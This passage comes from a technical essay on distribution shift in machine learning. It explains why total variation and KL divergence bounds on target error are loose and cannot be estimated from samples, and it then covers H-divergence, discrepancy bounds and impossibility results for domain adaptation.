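Landesberg and Narayan also measured coverage on 4,961 real prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They defined a region containing 90% of the new model's answers and counted how many of the old model's answers fell inside it. For models that differed meaningfully, 19% to 49% did. TV is at least the difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, so here it is at least 0.41 to 0.71. The true TV may be much larger, since the region depends on only one number per answer, the average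 improbability of its tokens under the new model. This is probably also why coverage was much higher than we would expect from an exponential law for long answers.

They give 0.03 nats per token as an example of a tiny divergence that still makes coverage negligible at typical answer lengths. Measurements by Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, suggest this figure is realistic. They trained small language models on an artificial language whose next-token probabilities they knew. Across 150,000 contexts, the smallest KL between the true and learned distributions was 0.035 nats. They also fine-tuned larger models on human answers to opinion surveys. With all the data, the median KL for a single multiple-choice answer was still between 0.012 and 0.045 nats.

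Skobelev and colleagues were studying the diversity of a model's output, which they measure by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They prove that this probability differs between the model and its target population by at most √KL. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to pairs of answers, which have twice the KL of single answers. By the chain rule, the bound for whole answers is

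√(average length × average KL per token)

The bound is informative only while the total KL is below 1 nat, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. At 0.03 nats per token, this limits it to answers of up to 33 tokens. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the bound provides no quantitative information about their programming experiment, where answers can run to hundreds of tokens. They call a second version, which limits the relative difference, "usually vacuous". It divides by the probability that two answers from the target population match, which is close to zero for open-ended writing.

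Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can leave most of a model's next-token distributions almost unchanged. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with versions fine-tuned this way. On competition mathematics problems, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' next-token distributions was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distributions at many more positions.

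Sparse changes still add up over a long answer. If 2% of positions contribute 0.5 nats each and the rest contribute nothing, an answer of 2,000 tokens has a KL of 20 nats. Their location also matters. When the team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers, the accuracy gains from training gradually reappeared. The chain rule, however, counts 0.5 nats at a decisive step of a proof the same as 0.5 nats at a choice between two synonyms.

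### Inputs that the source never produces

A Gaussian has positive density at every point, so the KL in the running example is always finite. With real data, it can be infinite. Suppose a hospital's new scanner prints its model number in the corner of every image, and no training image has that mark. A radiologist would barely notice the difference, but the event "the mark is present" has probability 1 under T and 0 under S. TV is therefore 1, KL is infinite in both directions, and every other f-divergence is at its maximum too.

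The difference between training and test images can be invisible. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If one camera's software produces only even numbers and another's only odd ones, TV is 1, even though two photographs of the same scene may differ by only one level at each pixel.

Arjovsky makes this point about adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered very slightly to make a classifier fail. These images can lie entirely outside the support of the original distribution (the set of inputs it can produce) while remaining geometrically close to it. Arjovsky concludes that all f-divergences would be arbitrarily large. This is true of KL, but TV cannot exceed 1. The Wasserstein distance would stay small.

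Random noise makes KL finite but not small. Suppose repeated photographs of one scene have independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels in each of the 150,528 values. Brightening every value by one level then shifts each coordinate by a tenth of a standard deviation. This is the same shift as in the running example, and the KL is again 753 nats.

Language models have a similar problem with disjoint supports because the software that runs them often discards the least likely tokens before choosing one. If the updated model keeps a token that the old one discards in the same context, KL(T||S) is infinite. The Qwen Pilot Team chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence partly for this reason.

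### What a bounded density ratio would require

Assuming a bound on the ratio of target to source density rules out such cases, but *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this assumption is much stronger than it looks. If the target density is never more than nine times the source density, for example, KL is finite and the target error is at most nine times the source error.

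The results come from causal inference, where researchers compare treated and untreated people with similar recorded characteristics. They apply to any two distributions, so S can replace the untreated group and T the treated group. In an equal mixture of draws from S and T, each input has some probability of having come from T. "Strict overlap" means that this probability lies between η and 1 − η for every input. By Bayes' theorem, the density ratio then lies between b_min = η/(1 − η) and b_max = (1 − η)/η. For η = 0.1, the limits are 1/9 and 9.

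Their main theorem limits how far apart the means of the two distributions can be:

distance between the means ≤ √(V × B), with B = (1 − b_min)(b_max − 1)

V is the largest variance of S in any direction. A matching bound uses the variance of T, and the theorem takes the smaller of the two. For η = 0.1, √B is about 2.67. The formula for B does not include the number of coordinates.

The proof projects every input onto the line through the two means. The gap between the means equals the average over S of (r − 1) times the projection's deviation from its mean, where r is the density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the projection's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence is at most B because r averages 1 under S and stays between b_min and b_max.

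The limit on the total gap covers all d coordinates, so the average gap per coordinate is at most √(V × B / d). For independent coordinates with variance 1 and η = 0.1, that is 0.27 at 100 coordinates, 0.027 at 10,000 and 0.007 at 150,528. Above 711 coordinates, a shift of 0.1 in every coordinate violates the assumption. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the density ratio of two different Gaussians is unbounded even in one dimension, so Gaussian S and T can satisfy strict overlap only if they are identical.

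They prove a similar limit for KL. With equal numbers from S and T,

KL ≤ (1 − 2η) ln((1 − η)/η)

which is 1.76 nats for η = 0.1. Spread over 500 tokens, this allows an average of 0.0035 nats per token. Even a density ratio of up to 99 allows only 0.009 nats, less than a third of the 0.03 in the earlier calculation.

The theorem restricts the average over coordinates, so a few coordinates may still differ a lot. With η = 0.1, one coordinate could differ by 2.67 standard deviations if all the others matched. An important exception arises when T differs from S only through a few features. In the cats-and-dogs example, where a yellow pixel becomes more common and nothing else changes, the KL is 1.61 nats whatever the size of the photographs. Given the colour of that pixel, the rest of the image has the same distribution under S and T, so the other terms in the chain rule are zero. Assuming a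 bounded density ratio for large images therefore amounts to assuming a shift of this restricted kind, or one that is extremely small in most coordinates.

Strict overlap also implies that no classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs with an accuracy above 1 − η, which can be tested. If a classifier reaches 95% accuracy on a balanced test set, η cannot be 0.1. In the running example, the best classifier exceeds 90% accuracy once the inputs have about 657 coordinates.

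Researchers in causal inference often respond to poor overlap by discarding the inputs that cause it. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share they can keep is at most the error rate of the best source-versus-target classifier divided by the desired η. For η = 0.1 in the running example, they can keep at most 57% of the inputs at 1,000 coordinates and about three in a million at 10,000. At 10,000 coordinates, a guarantee for the inputs they keep would cover almost none of the cases the model has to handle.

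D'Amour and colleagues also point out that recording more about each person makes it more plausible that the researchers have accounted for every relevant difference between the groups, but makes overlap harder to satisfy. Bounds on test error involve a similar tradeoff. A more detailed input makes it more plausible that the same labelling rule holds under S and T, which would make the label-change term zero, but it also increases the distance term.

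### Data near a low-dimensional set

Real images, however, don't have 150,528 independent coordinates. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and far fewer numbers might be enough to describe most photographs. The theorem of D'Amour and colleagues allows for this. If a few hidden factors drive most of the variation, V grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, and the limit on the average gap no longer shrinks. In that case, all but a vanishing share of the variance must lie in a fixed number of directions under both S and T.

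Suppose we change the running example so that every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.5, which could come from overall brightness varying between photographs. If T raises every coordinate by 0.1, the KL no longer grows without limit as coordinates are added, but levels off at 0.01 nats. For a 224 by 224 image, the TV is 0.056 and the TV bound on the target error is about 11%, which is quite good. S already contains photographs of many brightnesses, so a slightly brighter set is hard to distinguish from it.

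Now suppose T raises half of the coordinates by 0.1, including the first, and lowers the other half by 0.1. The target error doesn't change, because the classifier and the label still depend only on the first coordinate. But the KL is now 0.01 nats per coordinate, twice as much as with independent coordinates, or 1,505 nats for the image. It is larger because source photographs almost never have this pattern, since their coordinates tend to rise and fall together.

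A higher correlation brings the data closer to a one-dimensional set and sharpens the contrast. At a correlation of 0.99, raising half the coordinates by 0.01 and lowering the other half by 0.01 gives a KL of 753 nats. At a correlation of 1, all coordinates are equal and the source data lie exactly on a line. Shifting every coordinate by 0.1 keeps the data on that line and gives a KL of 0.005 nats in any number of dimensions. Any shift off the line, however small, makes the supports disjoint, so the TV is 1 and the KL is infinite.

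Low-dimensional structure helps only if the shift stays within the set where the source data lie. A change in the mix of subjects or in overall lighting might stay within it. A new sensor, a different compression setting or a printed mark usually changes images in ways not seen in the source data, and then the structure makes KL and TV larger.

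## Why neither distance can be estimated from samples

The TV and KL figures so far come from distributions whose formulas we know. Someone deploying a model usually has only a finite set of source inputs and perhaps some unlabelled target inputs. To use the bounds, they need an upper limit on the distance that holds with, say, 95% confidence. Without further assumptions, no procedure can produce a useful upper limit, even when the two distributions are identical.

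### A trillion points

Suppose S is uniform on a trillion points and T is uniform on a randomly chosen half of them. The total variation distance between S and T is 0.5, because a draw from S lands outside the chosen half with probability 0.5 and a draw from T never does.

If we draw 100,000 points from each distribution, the expected number of matching pairs is 0.005 within the source sample, 0.01 within the target sample and 0.01 between the two. All 200,000 points are therefore different with a probability of about 97.5%. When they are, every possible set of points is equally likely because we picked the half at random. The same would be true if both samples came from S, so the data can't distinguish a TV of 0.5 from a TV of 0.

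The same data also fit a TV of 1. If S is uniform on one random half and T on the other, the samples again contain no repeats about 98% of the time. A 95% upper limit that is valid for all distributions must return 1 at least 95% of the time in this case. Samples without repeats look the same here as they do when the two distributions are identical, so the limit must also return 1 for identical distributions at least 93% of the time.

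The inability to estimate either distance from samples has little to do with the classifier. In the first example, a classifier with a source error of 5% has a target error of almost exactly 5% for nearly every choice of half, and at most 10% for the worst half.

Ten million draws from each distribution would produce enough repeats to reveal the difference, but the problem returns on a large enough set of points. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) uses a random half of n points to show that an arbitrary distribution can't be learned from far fewer than n draws. Deciding whether two distributions are identical or far apart takes fewer draws, but still on the order of n^(2/3), or 100 million for a trillion points. In the hard case, both distributions spread half of their probability over the same n^(2/3) common points and the other half over rare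 points that they don't share. TV is 0.5, but repeats among the common points hide the informative repeats among the rare points. The proof of the n^(2/3) limit in the paper's first version, from 2000, had gaps that Paul Valiant later closed.

Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) concluded in *Detecting Change in Data Streams* that no fixed sample size is enough to detect even a large TV on an infinite domain such as the real line, because n^(2/3) grows without limit. They also call TV "overly sensitive" for practical purposes. For example, if S is uniform between 0 and 1, and T is the same except that it never produces a number whose ninth decimal digit is 5, TV is 0.1. Ben-David and colleagues base their first objection to the TV bound on these two papers.

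*Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) cites an older result about the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a two-class problem. For every sample size and every method of estimating that error, some pair of class distributions makes the estimate wrong by nearly 1/4 on average. If the two classes are "source" and "target", the lowest error is (1 − TV)/2, so the estimate of TV is wrong by nearly 1/2. Someone who ignored the data and always estimated TV as 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 1/2.

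### When the number of possible inputs is known

Estimation becomes possible if the inputs come from a known, finite number k of points. The naive method, which computes TV between the observed frequencies, needs many more than k draws. *Estimating the Unseen* (Valiant and Valiant, 2015) gives an example with two samples of 1,000 draws each, both from the uniform distribution on 10,000 points. The samples share only about 90 points, so the naive estimate is about 0.91, although the true TV is 0.

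Their own method counts how many points occur once in each sample, how many occur twice in one and once in the other, and so on. It then looks for a pair of distributions that would typically produce such counts. Two identical uniform distributions on 10,000 points would give an overlap of about 90 points, so the method can recognise them as close. It needs a number of draws proportional to k/log k, and they show that no method can do substantially better. With fewer than some constant times k/log k draws, every estimator has less than a 51% chance of getting within 0.49 of the true TV for at least one pair of distributions.

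For a trillion points, k/log k is about 36 billion, ignoring constants. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels, k is about 10^7398, and dividing by log k only reduces this to 10^7394. A text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^2349 possibilities. Most of these images and texts are gibberish that never occurs, so the relevant k is smaller, but nobody knows how much smaller. Two collections of photographs normally have no image exactly in common, so the counts look the same whether TV is 0 or 1.

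Testing whether S and T are identical takes fewer draws than estimating TV. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2013) proves that on the order of n^(2/3) draws are enough to distinguish identical distributions on n points from distributions separated by a large fixed distance. But such a test can't certify that a real shift is small, because real distributions are almost never identical. On a domain of a trillion points, the test of Batu and colleagues is guaranteed to accept with high probability only if TV is below about two in a million.

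Estimating TV is also much harder than measuring the error it is supposed to bound. A thousand labelled target inputs would be enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, regardless of how many possible inputs there are. The distance bounds are meant for cases where such labels aren't available.

### KL and the logarithm of the sample size

KL is hard to estimate even with two possible outcomes. Suppose T is a fair coin and 1,000 tosses of the source coin, S, all come up tails. If S lands heads once in a million tosses, KL(T||S) is 6.2 nats. If it lands heads once in 10^100 tosses, KL is 114 nats. A thousand tosses can't distinguish these cases, although TV is practically 0.5 in both and easy to estimate. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) uses a pair of this kind to prove that every estimator has an infinite worst-case squared error,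 whatever the sample sizes. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) independently reaches the same conclusion.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that settling for a lower bound on KL instead of an estimate doesn't help much when KL is large. Suppose a method is given T exactly and N draws from S, and returns a number that, for all distributions, is below KL(T||S) with probability at least 1 − δ. Then that number is below ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

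The proof replaces S with a new source that draws from T with probability 1/N and from S otherwise. The density of T is at most N times that of the new source, so the KL between them is at most ln N. But N draws from the new source have at least a 1 in 4 chance of containing nothing from T, and then they are distributed exactly like draws from S. So if the method's answer often exceeded ln N on draws from S, it would also exceed ln N too often on draws from the new source, where that answer is wrong.

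With 100,000 draws the limit is 11.5 nats, and with a million it is 13.8. Certifying the 753 nats of the shifted Gaussian example at 224 by 224 pixels would take about 10^327 draws. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a version of the theorem for the more common case where both distributions are known only through samples.

The theorem does not rule out upper bounds, which a guarantee on test error needs, but a simpler version of the same trick shows that the situation for them is worse. If one part in a trillion of T is replaced with an input that S never produces, KL(T||S) becomes infinite, although the target error changes by at most one part in a trillion. A sample of 100,000 target inputs has only a one in ten million chance of containing that input. A 95% upper bound that holds for all distributions must therefore be infinite about 95% of the time,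 even when S and T are identical.

This argument fails if S is a language model that gives every possible text a probability above some known minimum. KL(T||S) is the cross-entropy (the average of −ln S(x) over draws from T) minus the entropy of T. McAllester and Stratos point out that an average over N samples estimates the cross-entropy with an error that shrinks like 1/√N. But an upper bound on KL also needs a lower bound on the entropy of T, and they prove that no distribution-free lower bound on entropy can be much larger than 2 ln N.

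For example, suppose S writes answers with an entropy of 500 nats, and T is either S itself or a random pick from a list of 10^14 answers that S wrote earlier. A million draws from T would almost certainly contain no repeats in either case, so we couldn't use them to tell the two cases apart. KL is 0 in the first case and about 468 nats in the second, so an upper bound computed from the draws can rarely be below 468 nats, even when T is S, if it has to be valid in both cases. McAllester and Stratos compare proving a lower bound on entropy to proving that superintelligence can't exist, because such a bound would mean that no predictor could ever do better than it.

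Estimates without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos tried several methods on pairs of correlated 128-dimensional Gaussian variables whose mutual information was 106.3 nats. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the variables' joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. With 128 samples per training step, one popular lower-bound method stopped at 4.85 nats, which is ln 128. Their own method, which subtracts one estimated entropy from another, gave 104.2 nats. However, they tuned all the methods using the true value, which is unknown in real applications.

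### What a domain discriminator measures

A common way to check for shift is to train a domain discriminator, which is a classifier that tries to tell source inputs from target inputs. The inputs it labels "target" form a single event, and TV is at least the difference between the probabilities of that event under T and S. As Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, write it,

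TV ≥ accuracy on source inputs + accuracy on target inputs − 1

With equal numbers of source and target inputs, the right-hand side is 1 minus twice the error rate. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that this value is less than TV by exactly twice the difference between the discriminator's error rate and the lowest possible error rate. We can't calculate that difference without already knowing TV, so when a discriminator does no better than chance, the distributions may be close or the discriminator may be poor.

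In the shifted Gaussian example with 1,000 coordinates, a discriminator that uses only the first coordinate is right 52% of the time, which gives TV ≥ 0.04. Someone who mistook this lower bound for the TV would conclude that any classifier with a 5% source error has a target error of at most 9%. But the true TV is 0.89, and one such classifier in the previous section has a target error of 94%.

A reasonable discriminator can still miss a shift if its cutoff is poorly chosen. In an example from Michel and Näf, the source is a 12-dimensional Gaussian, and 1% of target inputs come from another Gaussian whose mean is shifted by 3 in two coordinates. TV is about 0.0097. They trained a random forest to estimate the probability that an input came from the target, and tested it on 10,000 inputs of each kind. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, its accuracies on the two kinds were 51.2% and 48.5%, which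 add up to less than 1 and so give no evidence of a shift. With a cutoff of 0.7, they were 99.87% and 0.75%, which add up to 1.0062 and so give a lower bound of about 0.0062 on TV, before any allowance for sampling error. Michel and Näf construct a valid bound that searches over all cutoffs, but it only bounds TV from below.

High discriminator accuracy can therefore prove that a shift is large, but low accuracy can't prove that it is small or confirm the strict overlap assumption of D'Amour and colleagues.

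### Assumptions that make estimation possible

Estimation works best under the strongest assumptions. Suppose S and T are known to be Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance 1, but their means are unknown. KL is then half the squared distance between the means. In the 224 by 224 example, 100,000 draws from each distribution are enough to estimate the 753 nats to within half a nat, after a small correction for sampling noise. Without the assumption, a guaranteed lower bound of this size would take the 10^327 draws mentioned above. But the estimate is only as good as the assumed formula, and Kifer and colleagues reject this approach for their own problem because real data rarely follow "nice" parametric distributions.

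KL can be estimated on a finite domain if the density ratio has a known upper limit. Bu and colleagues show that for a domain of k points, the number of target draws must be large compared with k/log k, and the number of source draws must be larger still, by a factor equal to the limit. With a trillion points and a limit of 1,000, that means tens of billions of target draws and tens of trillions of source draws. D'Amour and colleagues show that high-dimensional inputs also rarely satisfy such a limit.

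For continuous data, researchers usually assume that the densities are smooth, so that nearby draws help estimate the density at a point. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020) proves that estimating KL divergence from nearest-neighbour distances is then close to the best possible method. In high dimensions, however, few draws are nearby. With only 12 coordinates, dividing each into ten intervals produces a trillion cells. The smoothness assumption also excludes some shifts that matter, such as the new scanner's printed mark.

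A newer estimator, in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), still needs assumptions of this sort. For divergences such as KL, the density ratio must stay between two positive constants. For TV, the estimated ratios must not cluster at particular values around 1. With N samples, the main part of the estimator's error shrinks like N^(−(θ − 1)/(2(θ + 1))), where θ is a parameter in the assumptions. If θ is 2, halving this part takes 64 times as much data.

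*Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (Rubenstein et al., 2019) gets faster convergence rates by assuming the structure of autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs. This assumption suits distributions that a network produces, but it doesn't help with photographs from an unfamiliar camera.

Kifer and colleagues leave the distributions unrestricted and limit the events instead. Their A-distance is twice the largest difference in probability over a chosen family of events A. If the family is not too complex, the number of draws needed to estimate this distance doesn't depend on the size of the domain. In the trillion-point example, if the points are numbered in order and A contains all intervals, a random half gives every interval the same probability as S does to within roughly one in a million. With 100,000 draws from each distribution, we can confirm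 that the largest difference is at most about one percentage point.

However, this distance doesn't measure how the distributions differ on events outside the family. If the inputs a classifier gets wrong don't form an interval, a small distance over intervals doesn't limit its target error. The family has to include the sets on which the classifier could be wrong, so Ben-David and colleagues build it from the hypothesis class.

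## Distances restricted to what a class of models can express

A learner's hypothesis class, H, is the set of all classifiers it could output, such as all linear rules or all networks with a fixed architecture. If the correct rule is also in H, the learner's classifier can be wrong only on a set where two members of H disagree. A distance that compares the source and target distributions only on such sets therefore still bounds the target error. This distance can be far below TV when H is small, but often isn't when H is large.

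### From events to disagreements

Kifer and colleagues let the user choose the family of events in their A-distance. For environmental measurements on a map, they suggest rectangles or circles. For numbers on a line, if the family consists of all sets of numbers below some threshold t, the A-distance equals, up to a factor of 2, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a classical measure of the difference between two samples.

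Ben-David and colleagues compare probabilities only on sets defined by classifiers in H, each set being the inputs that one classifier labels 1. Their H-divergence is twice the largest difference in probability over these sets. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that this divergence is zero for every pair of distributions if H contains only the two constant classifiers, and twice TV if H contains every function.

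The H-divergence doesn't bound the target error by itself. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a counterexample. Inputs are points in a square centred on the origin. The source fills the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, the target fills the other two, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half. Let H consist of thresholds on a single coordinate, in either direction. The classifier "1 in the left half" is always right on the source and always wrong on the target. Yet each coordinate on its own has the same distribution under S and T, so the H-divergence is zero.

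*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) gave an early bound that used the H-divergence. The theorem is false as printed, because in the quadrant example every term of the bound is zero while the target error is 100%. The proof wrongly assumes that a single member of H can pick out the set where two classifiers disagree.

The 2010 article corrects this by using the disagreement sets themselves. HΔH is the collection of all sets on which some pair of classifiers in H disagree, and the HΔH-divergence is twice the largest difference in probability over these sets. Half of it is the discrepancy:

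disc(S, T) = largest value of |S(h ≠ h′) − T(h ≠ h′)|, for h and h′ in H

In the quadrant example, "left half" and "upper half" always agree on the source and always disagree on the target, so the discrepancy is 1.

Mansour and colleagues named the discrepancy and defined it for other losses too. They replace the probability of disagreement with the average loss between two models' outputs, such as the squared difference between two predicted prices. The discrepancy can be zero for two different distributions, even with a reasonable class and loss. This is an advantage here, because differences that no pair of models in H can express don't affect the error.

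### Why samples are enough

The VC dimension, a common measure of a class's complexity, is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Thresholds of the form "x > t" on a line have VC dimension 1, because none of them can label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Linear classifiers on d coordinates have VC dimension d + 1.

A finite VC dimension limits how many different subsets of a sample the class can pick out. For example, two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval, and intervals can pick out only about 20 billion subsets of 200,000 points, while TV counts all 2^200,000. For any single event, the chance that its frequency in the sample is far from its true probability falls exponentially with the sample size. To cover all the events at once, the guarantee multiplies that chance by the number of subsets. It remains useful with 20 billion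 subsets but not with 2^200,000.

For a class of VC dimension v and m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, Ben-David and colleagues add this allowance to the discrepancy measured on the samples:

4 √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

With 100,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.067 for thresholds on a line and 1.98 for linear classifiers on 1,000 coordinates. An allowance of 1.98 alone makes the bound vacuous. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 60 million inputs from each distribution, whereas no number of inputs would be enough with TV.

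Mansour and colleagues use Rademacher complexity instead of the VC dimension. It measures how closely the best function in the class can match random coin tosses, one per sample point, averaged over many rounds. A class that can match random noise well can also find differences between two samples from the same distribution. Because Rademacher complexity depends on the data, it can give a smaller allowance for sampling error than the VC dimension, which has to cover the worst case.

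A domain discriminator has a better-defined role here than it had for TV. If H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, the H-divergence between two samples is exactly 2(1 − 2e), where e is the lowest error rate of any classifier in H at telling source inputs from target inputs. For the discrepancy, the discriminator must come from HΔH. Finding the best discriminator is intractable for most useful classes, and for linear classifiers even approximating its error is NP-hard. In practice, people train a discriminator with a smooth loss, but this can underestimate the distance. The 2006 paper takes this approach and acknowledges that the result is not a valid upper bound on the target error.

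### The bound and the joint error

The bound needs one more quantity. Let h* be the member of H with the smallest sum of source and target error, and call that sum the joint error, λ. Wherever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or h and h* disagree:

target error of h ≤ target error of h* + T(h ≠ h*)

Since h and h* both belong to H, the frequency of their disagreement changes by at most the discrepancy between S and T:

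T(h ≠ h*) ≤ S(h ≠ h*) + disc(S, T)

And wherever they disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong:

S(h ≠ h*) ≤ source error of h + source error of h*

Putting the three together gives Theorem 2 of Ben-David and colleagues, apart from the sampling allowance:

target error ≤ source error + disc(S, T) + λ

The joint error λ replaces the label-change term and avoids the defect that Chen and Xia found in that term, because it never requires the source rule's label for an input the source cannot produce. However, λ is small only if a single classifier in H works well on both distributions. Enlarging H can only lower λ, but it can only raise the discrepancy.

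If the same correct rule applies to both distributions and belongs to H, λ is zero. Otherwise the theorem can be loose even without any shift. Suppose S and T are identical, the labels are so noisy that the best member of H has an error of 20%, and the learner has found it. The discrepancy is zero and λ is 40%, so the theorem's bound on target error is 60%, while the actual error is 20%.

Theorem 8 of Mansour and colleagues avoids this. They use two reference classifiers, the best member of H on the source, h_S, and the best on the target, h_T:

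target error of h ≤ target error of h_T + S(h ≠ h_S) + disc(S, T) + S(h_S ≠ h_T)

In the noisy example this gives exactly 20%. They also describe an extreme case in which H has a single member. If that member has the same error on both distributions, Ben-David and colleagues' bound is three times that error, so it is vacuous once the error reaches one third. The bound from Theorem 8 is the target error itself, which is correct but cannot be calculated without target labels.

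Neither theorem always gives the tighter bound. Suppose H contains three classifiers: A is perfect on the source and wrong on 20% of target inputs, B is perfect on the target and wrong on 20% of source inputs, and C is wrong on 1% of inputs from each, all of which A or B also gets wrong. The discrepancy is 0.18 and λ is 0.02. For A, Theorem 2 gives a bound of 20%, which equals A's actual target error. Theorem 8 gives 38%, because A and B are the reference classifiers and they disagree on 20% of source inputs.

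### Where the discrepancy is still too large

In the shifted Gaussian example, the benefit of restricting the distance depends on the class. Let H be the set of thresholds on a single coordinate, in either direction. The classifier and the correct rule are both in H, so λ is zero. The largest change in disagreement is 0.040, which is the TV for one coordinate, and it occurs between a threshold at 0.05 and a constant classifier. The bound is therefore 9.0% for every d, whereas the TV bound is 105% for a colour image with 150,528 values. H includes thresholds on every coordinate, so nobody has to know in advance which one matters, and its VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of d.

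Now let H be all linear classifiers. One of them tests whether the average is above 0.05, which is the event that best separates S from T, so comparing it with a constant classifier gives a discrepancy equal to TV. The bound is then the same as the TV bound, 94% at 1,000 coordinates and vacuous at 10,000. Restricting the distance to linear classifiers gains nothing here, even though they are among the simplest in use. The classifier and the correct rule are still the same two thresholds, and their disagreement changes by only 0.0005 between S and T. The bound is large because it also covers pairs of classifiers unrelated to these two.

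Neural networks can express much more than linear classifiers. If a class of networks can fit any labelling of the available inputs, some network in it separates the source sample from the target sample perfectly. The discrepancy between the samples is then 1 even if the distributions S and T are identical.

The class of models can also cause trouble in problems that don't involve classification. *Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers (the architecture behind most language models) whose attention depends only on each input's position, not its value. The example task is finding the smallest number in a list. Training lists contain whole numbers from 0 to 3, and test lists contain whole numbers from 0 to 4. The loss is the absolute difference between the output and the correct answer.

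These networks can compute the minimum exactly by comparing numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Changing two signs in each comparison makes the network return the larger number instead, so the class also contains the maximum. In a long list, the minimum is almost certainly 0, while the maximum is almost certainly 3 in training and 4 in testing. The two functions therefore differ by about 3 on training lists and 4 on test lists, so the discrepancy is at least about 1 no matter how much data one collects.

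Back de Luca and colleagues describe the bound of 1 as a possible relative error of 25%, since the largest test value is 4. That figure understates how loose the bound is. On long lists the correct answer is nearly always 0, so a program that always answers 0 has a loss close to zero, well below the bound. A network that had learned the minimum would have no loss on either distribution. Back de Luca and colleagues suggest that a tighter bound would have to take into account which functions training finds.

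### What unlabelled data cannot settle

The joint error depends on target labels, which are usually missing when someone needs such a bound. The 2006 paper concedes that a labelling rule can match some members of H on the source but be far from all of those members on the target. It argues that this doesn't happen in realistic problems with a rich enough class, because the rule is "similarly simple" in both domains. This is plausible for spam or grammar, but it is an assumption about labels. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a small discrepancy cannot replace that assumption.

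Their construction alternates source and target points on a line. For example, take 2,000 evenly spaced points, with S uniform on the odd-numbered ones and T uniform on the even-numbered ones, and let H be thresholds. Any interval contains almost equal numbers of odd and even points, so the discrepancy is 0.001. Suppose all source points have label 0. The learner's data would be the same whether the target points all had label 0 or all had label 1. Any classifier's target errors in these two cases sum to 100%, so its error is at least 50% in one of them.

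Both cases are pure covariate shifts, since the two distributions share no points and one rule can label them all. When the target labels are 1, λ is 0.999, and Theorem 2 correctly allows an error of 100%. TV is 1, so the TV bound also allows this error. The general theorem covers every learning algorithm and every class with a finite VC dimension on an infinite domain. For any positive limit on the discrepancy, however small, there are distributions within that limit and a labelling rule for which the learner's target error is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

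A small joint error λ is not enough by itself either. Suppose S is uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 elsewhere. T lies above 0.99, again on points that alternate with the source points. Predicting 1 everywhere has a source error of 2%, and predicting 1 only below 0.97 has a source error of 1%. If the target labels are all 1, the constant classifier makes λ at most 0.02. If they are all 0, the threshold at 0.97 makes λ at most 0.01. λ is small in both cases, but the learner cannot tell which case it is in.

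Reweighting can increase the target error in the same setup. Mansour and colleagues propose reweighting the source examples to minimize their discrepancy from the target sample. For thresholds on a line, each source point's weight is the share of target points between it and the next source point. Here that puts nearly all the weight above 0.99, where the source labels are 1, so the learner predicts 1 on the target. Ordinary training selects the threshold at 0.97 and predicts 0. Reweighting therefore reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0.

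By Theorem 2, a small discrepancy and a small joint error are together sufficient. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting, because it cannot replace either condition and adds nothing when both hold. With TV as the distance, by contrast, covariate shift makes the label-change term zero. Using a smaller distance therefore requires a stronger assumption about labels.

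### Measuring the distance in a learned representation

If irrelevant detail in the inputs makes the discrepancy large, one remedy is to remove that detail. A representation is a function that turns each input into a list of features, which the classifier receives instead of the input. The bound applies to these features just as it does to raw inputs.

The 2006 paper tested this on a program that labels words with their part of speech, using financial news from the *Wall Street Journal* as the source and abstracts of biomedical papers as the target. It compared the raw features with two ways of compressing them to 200 numbers, one random and one learned. The learned method, structural correspondence learning, describes each feature by how often it occurs with "pivot" features that are common in both kinds of text.

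| Representation | A-distance (at most 2) | Training loss | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million raw features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random compression | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
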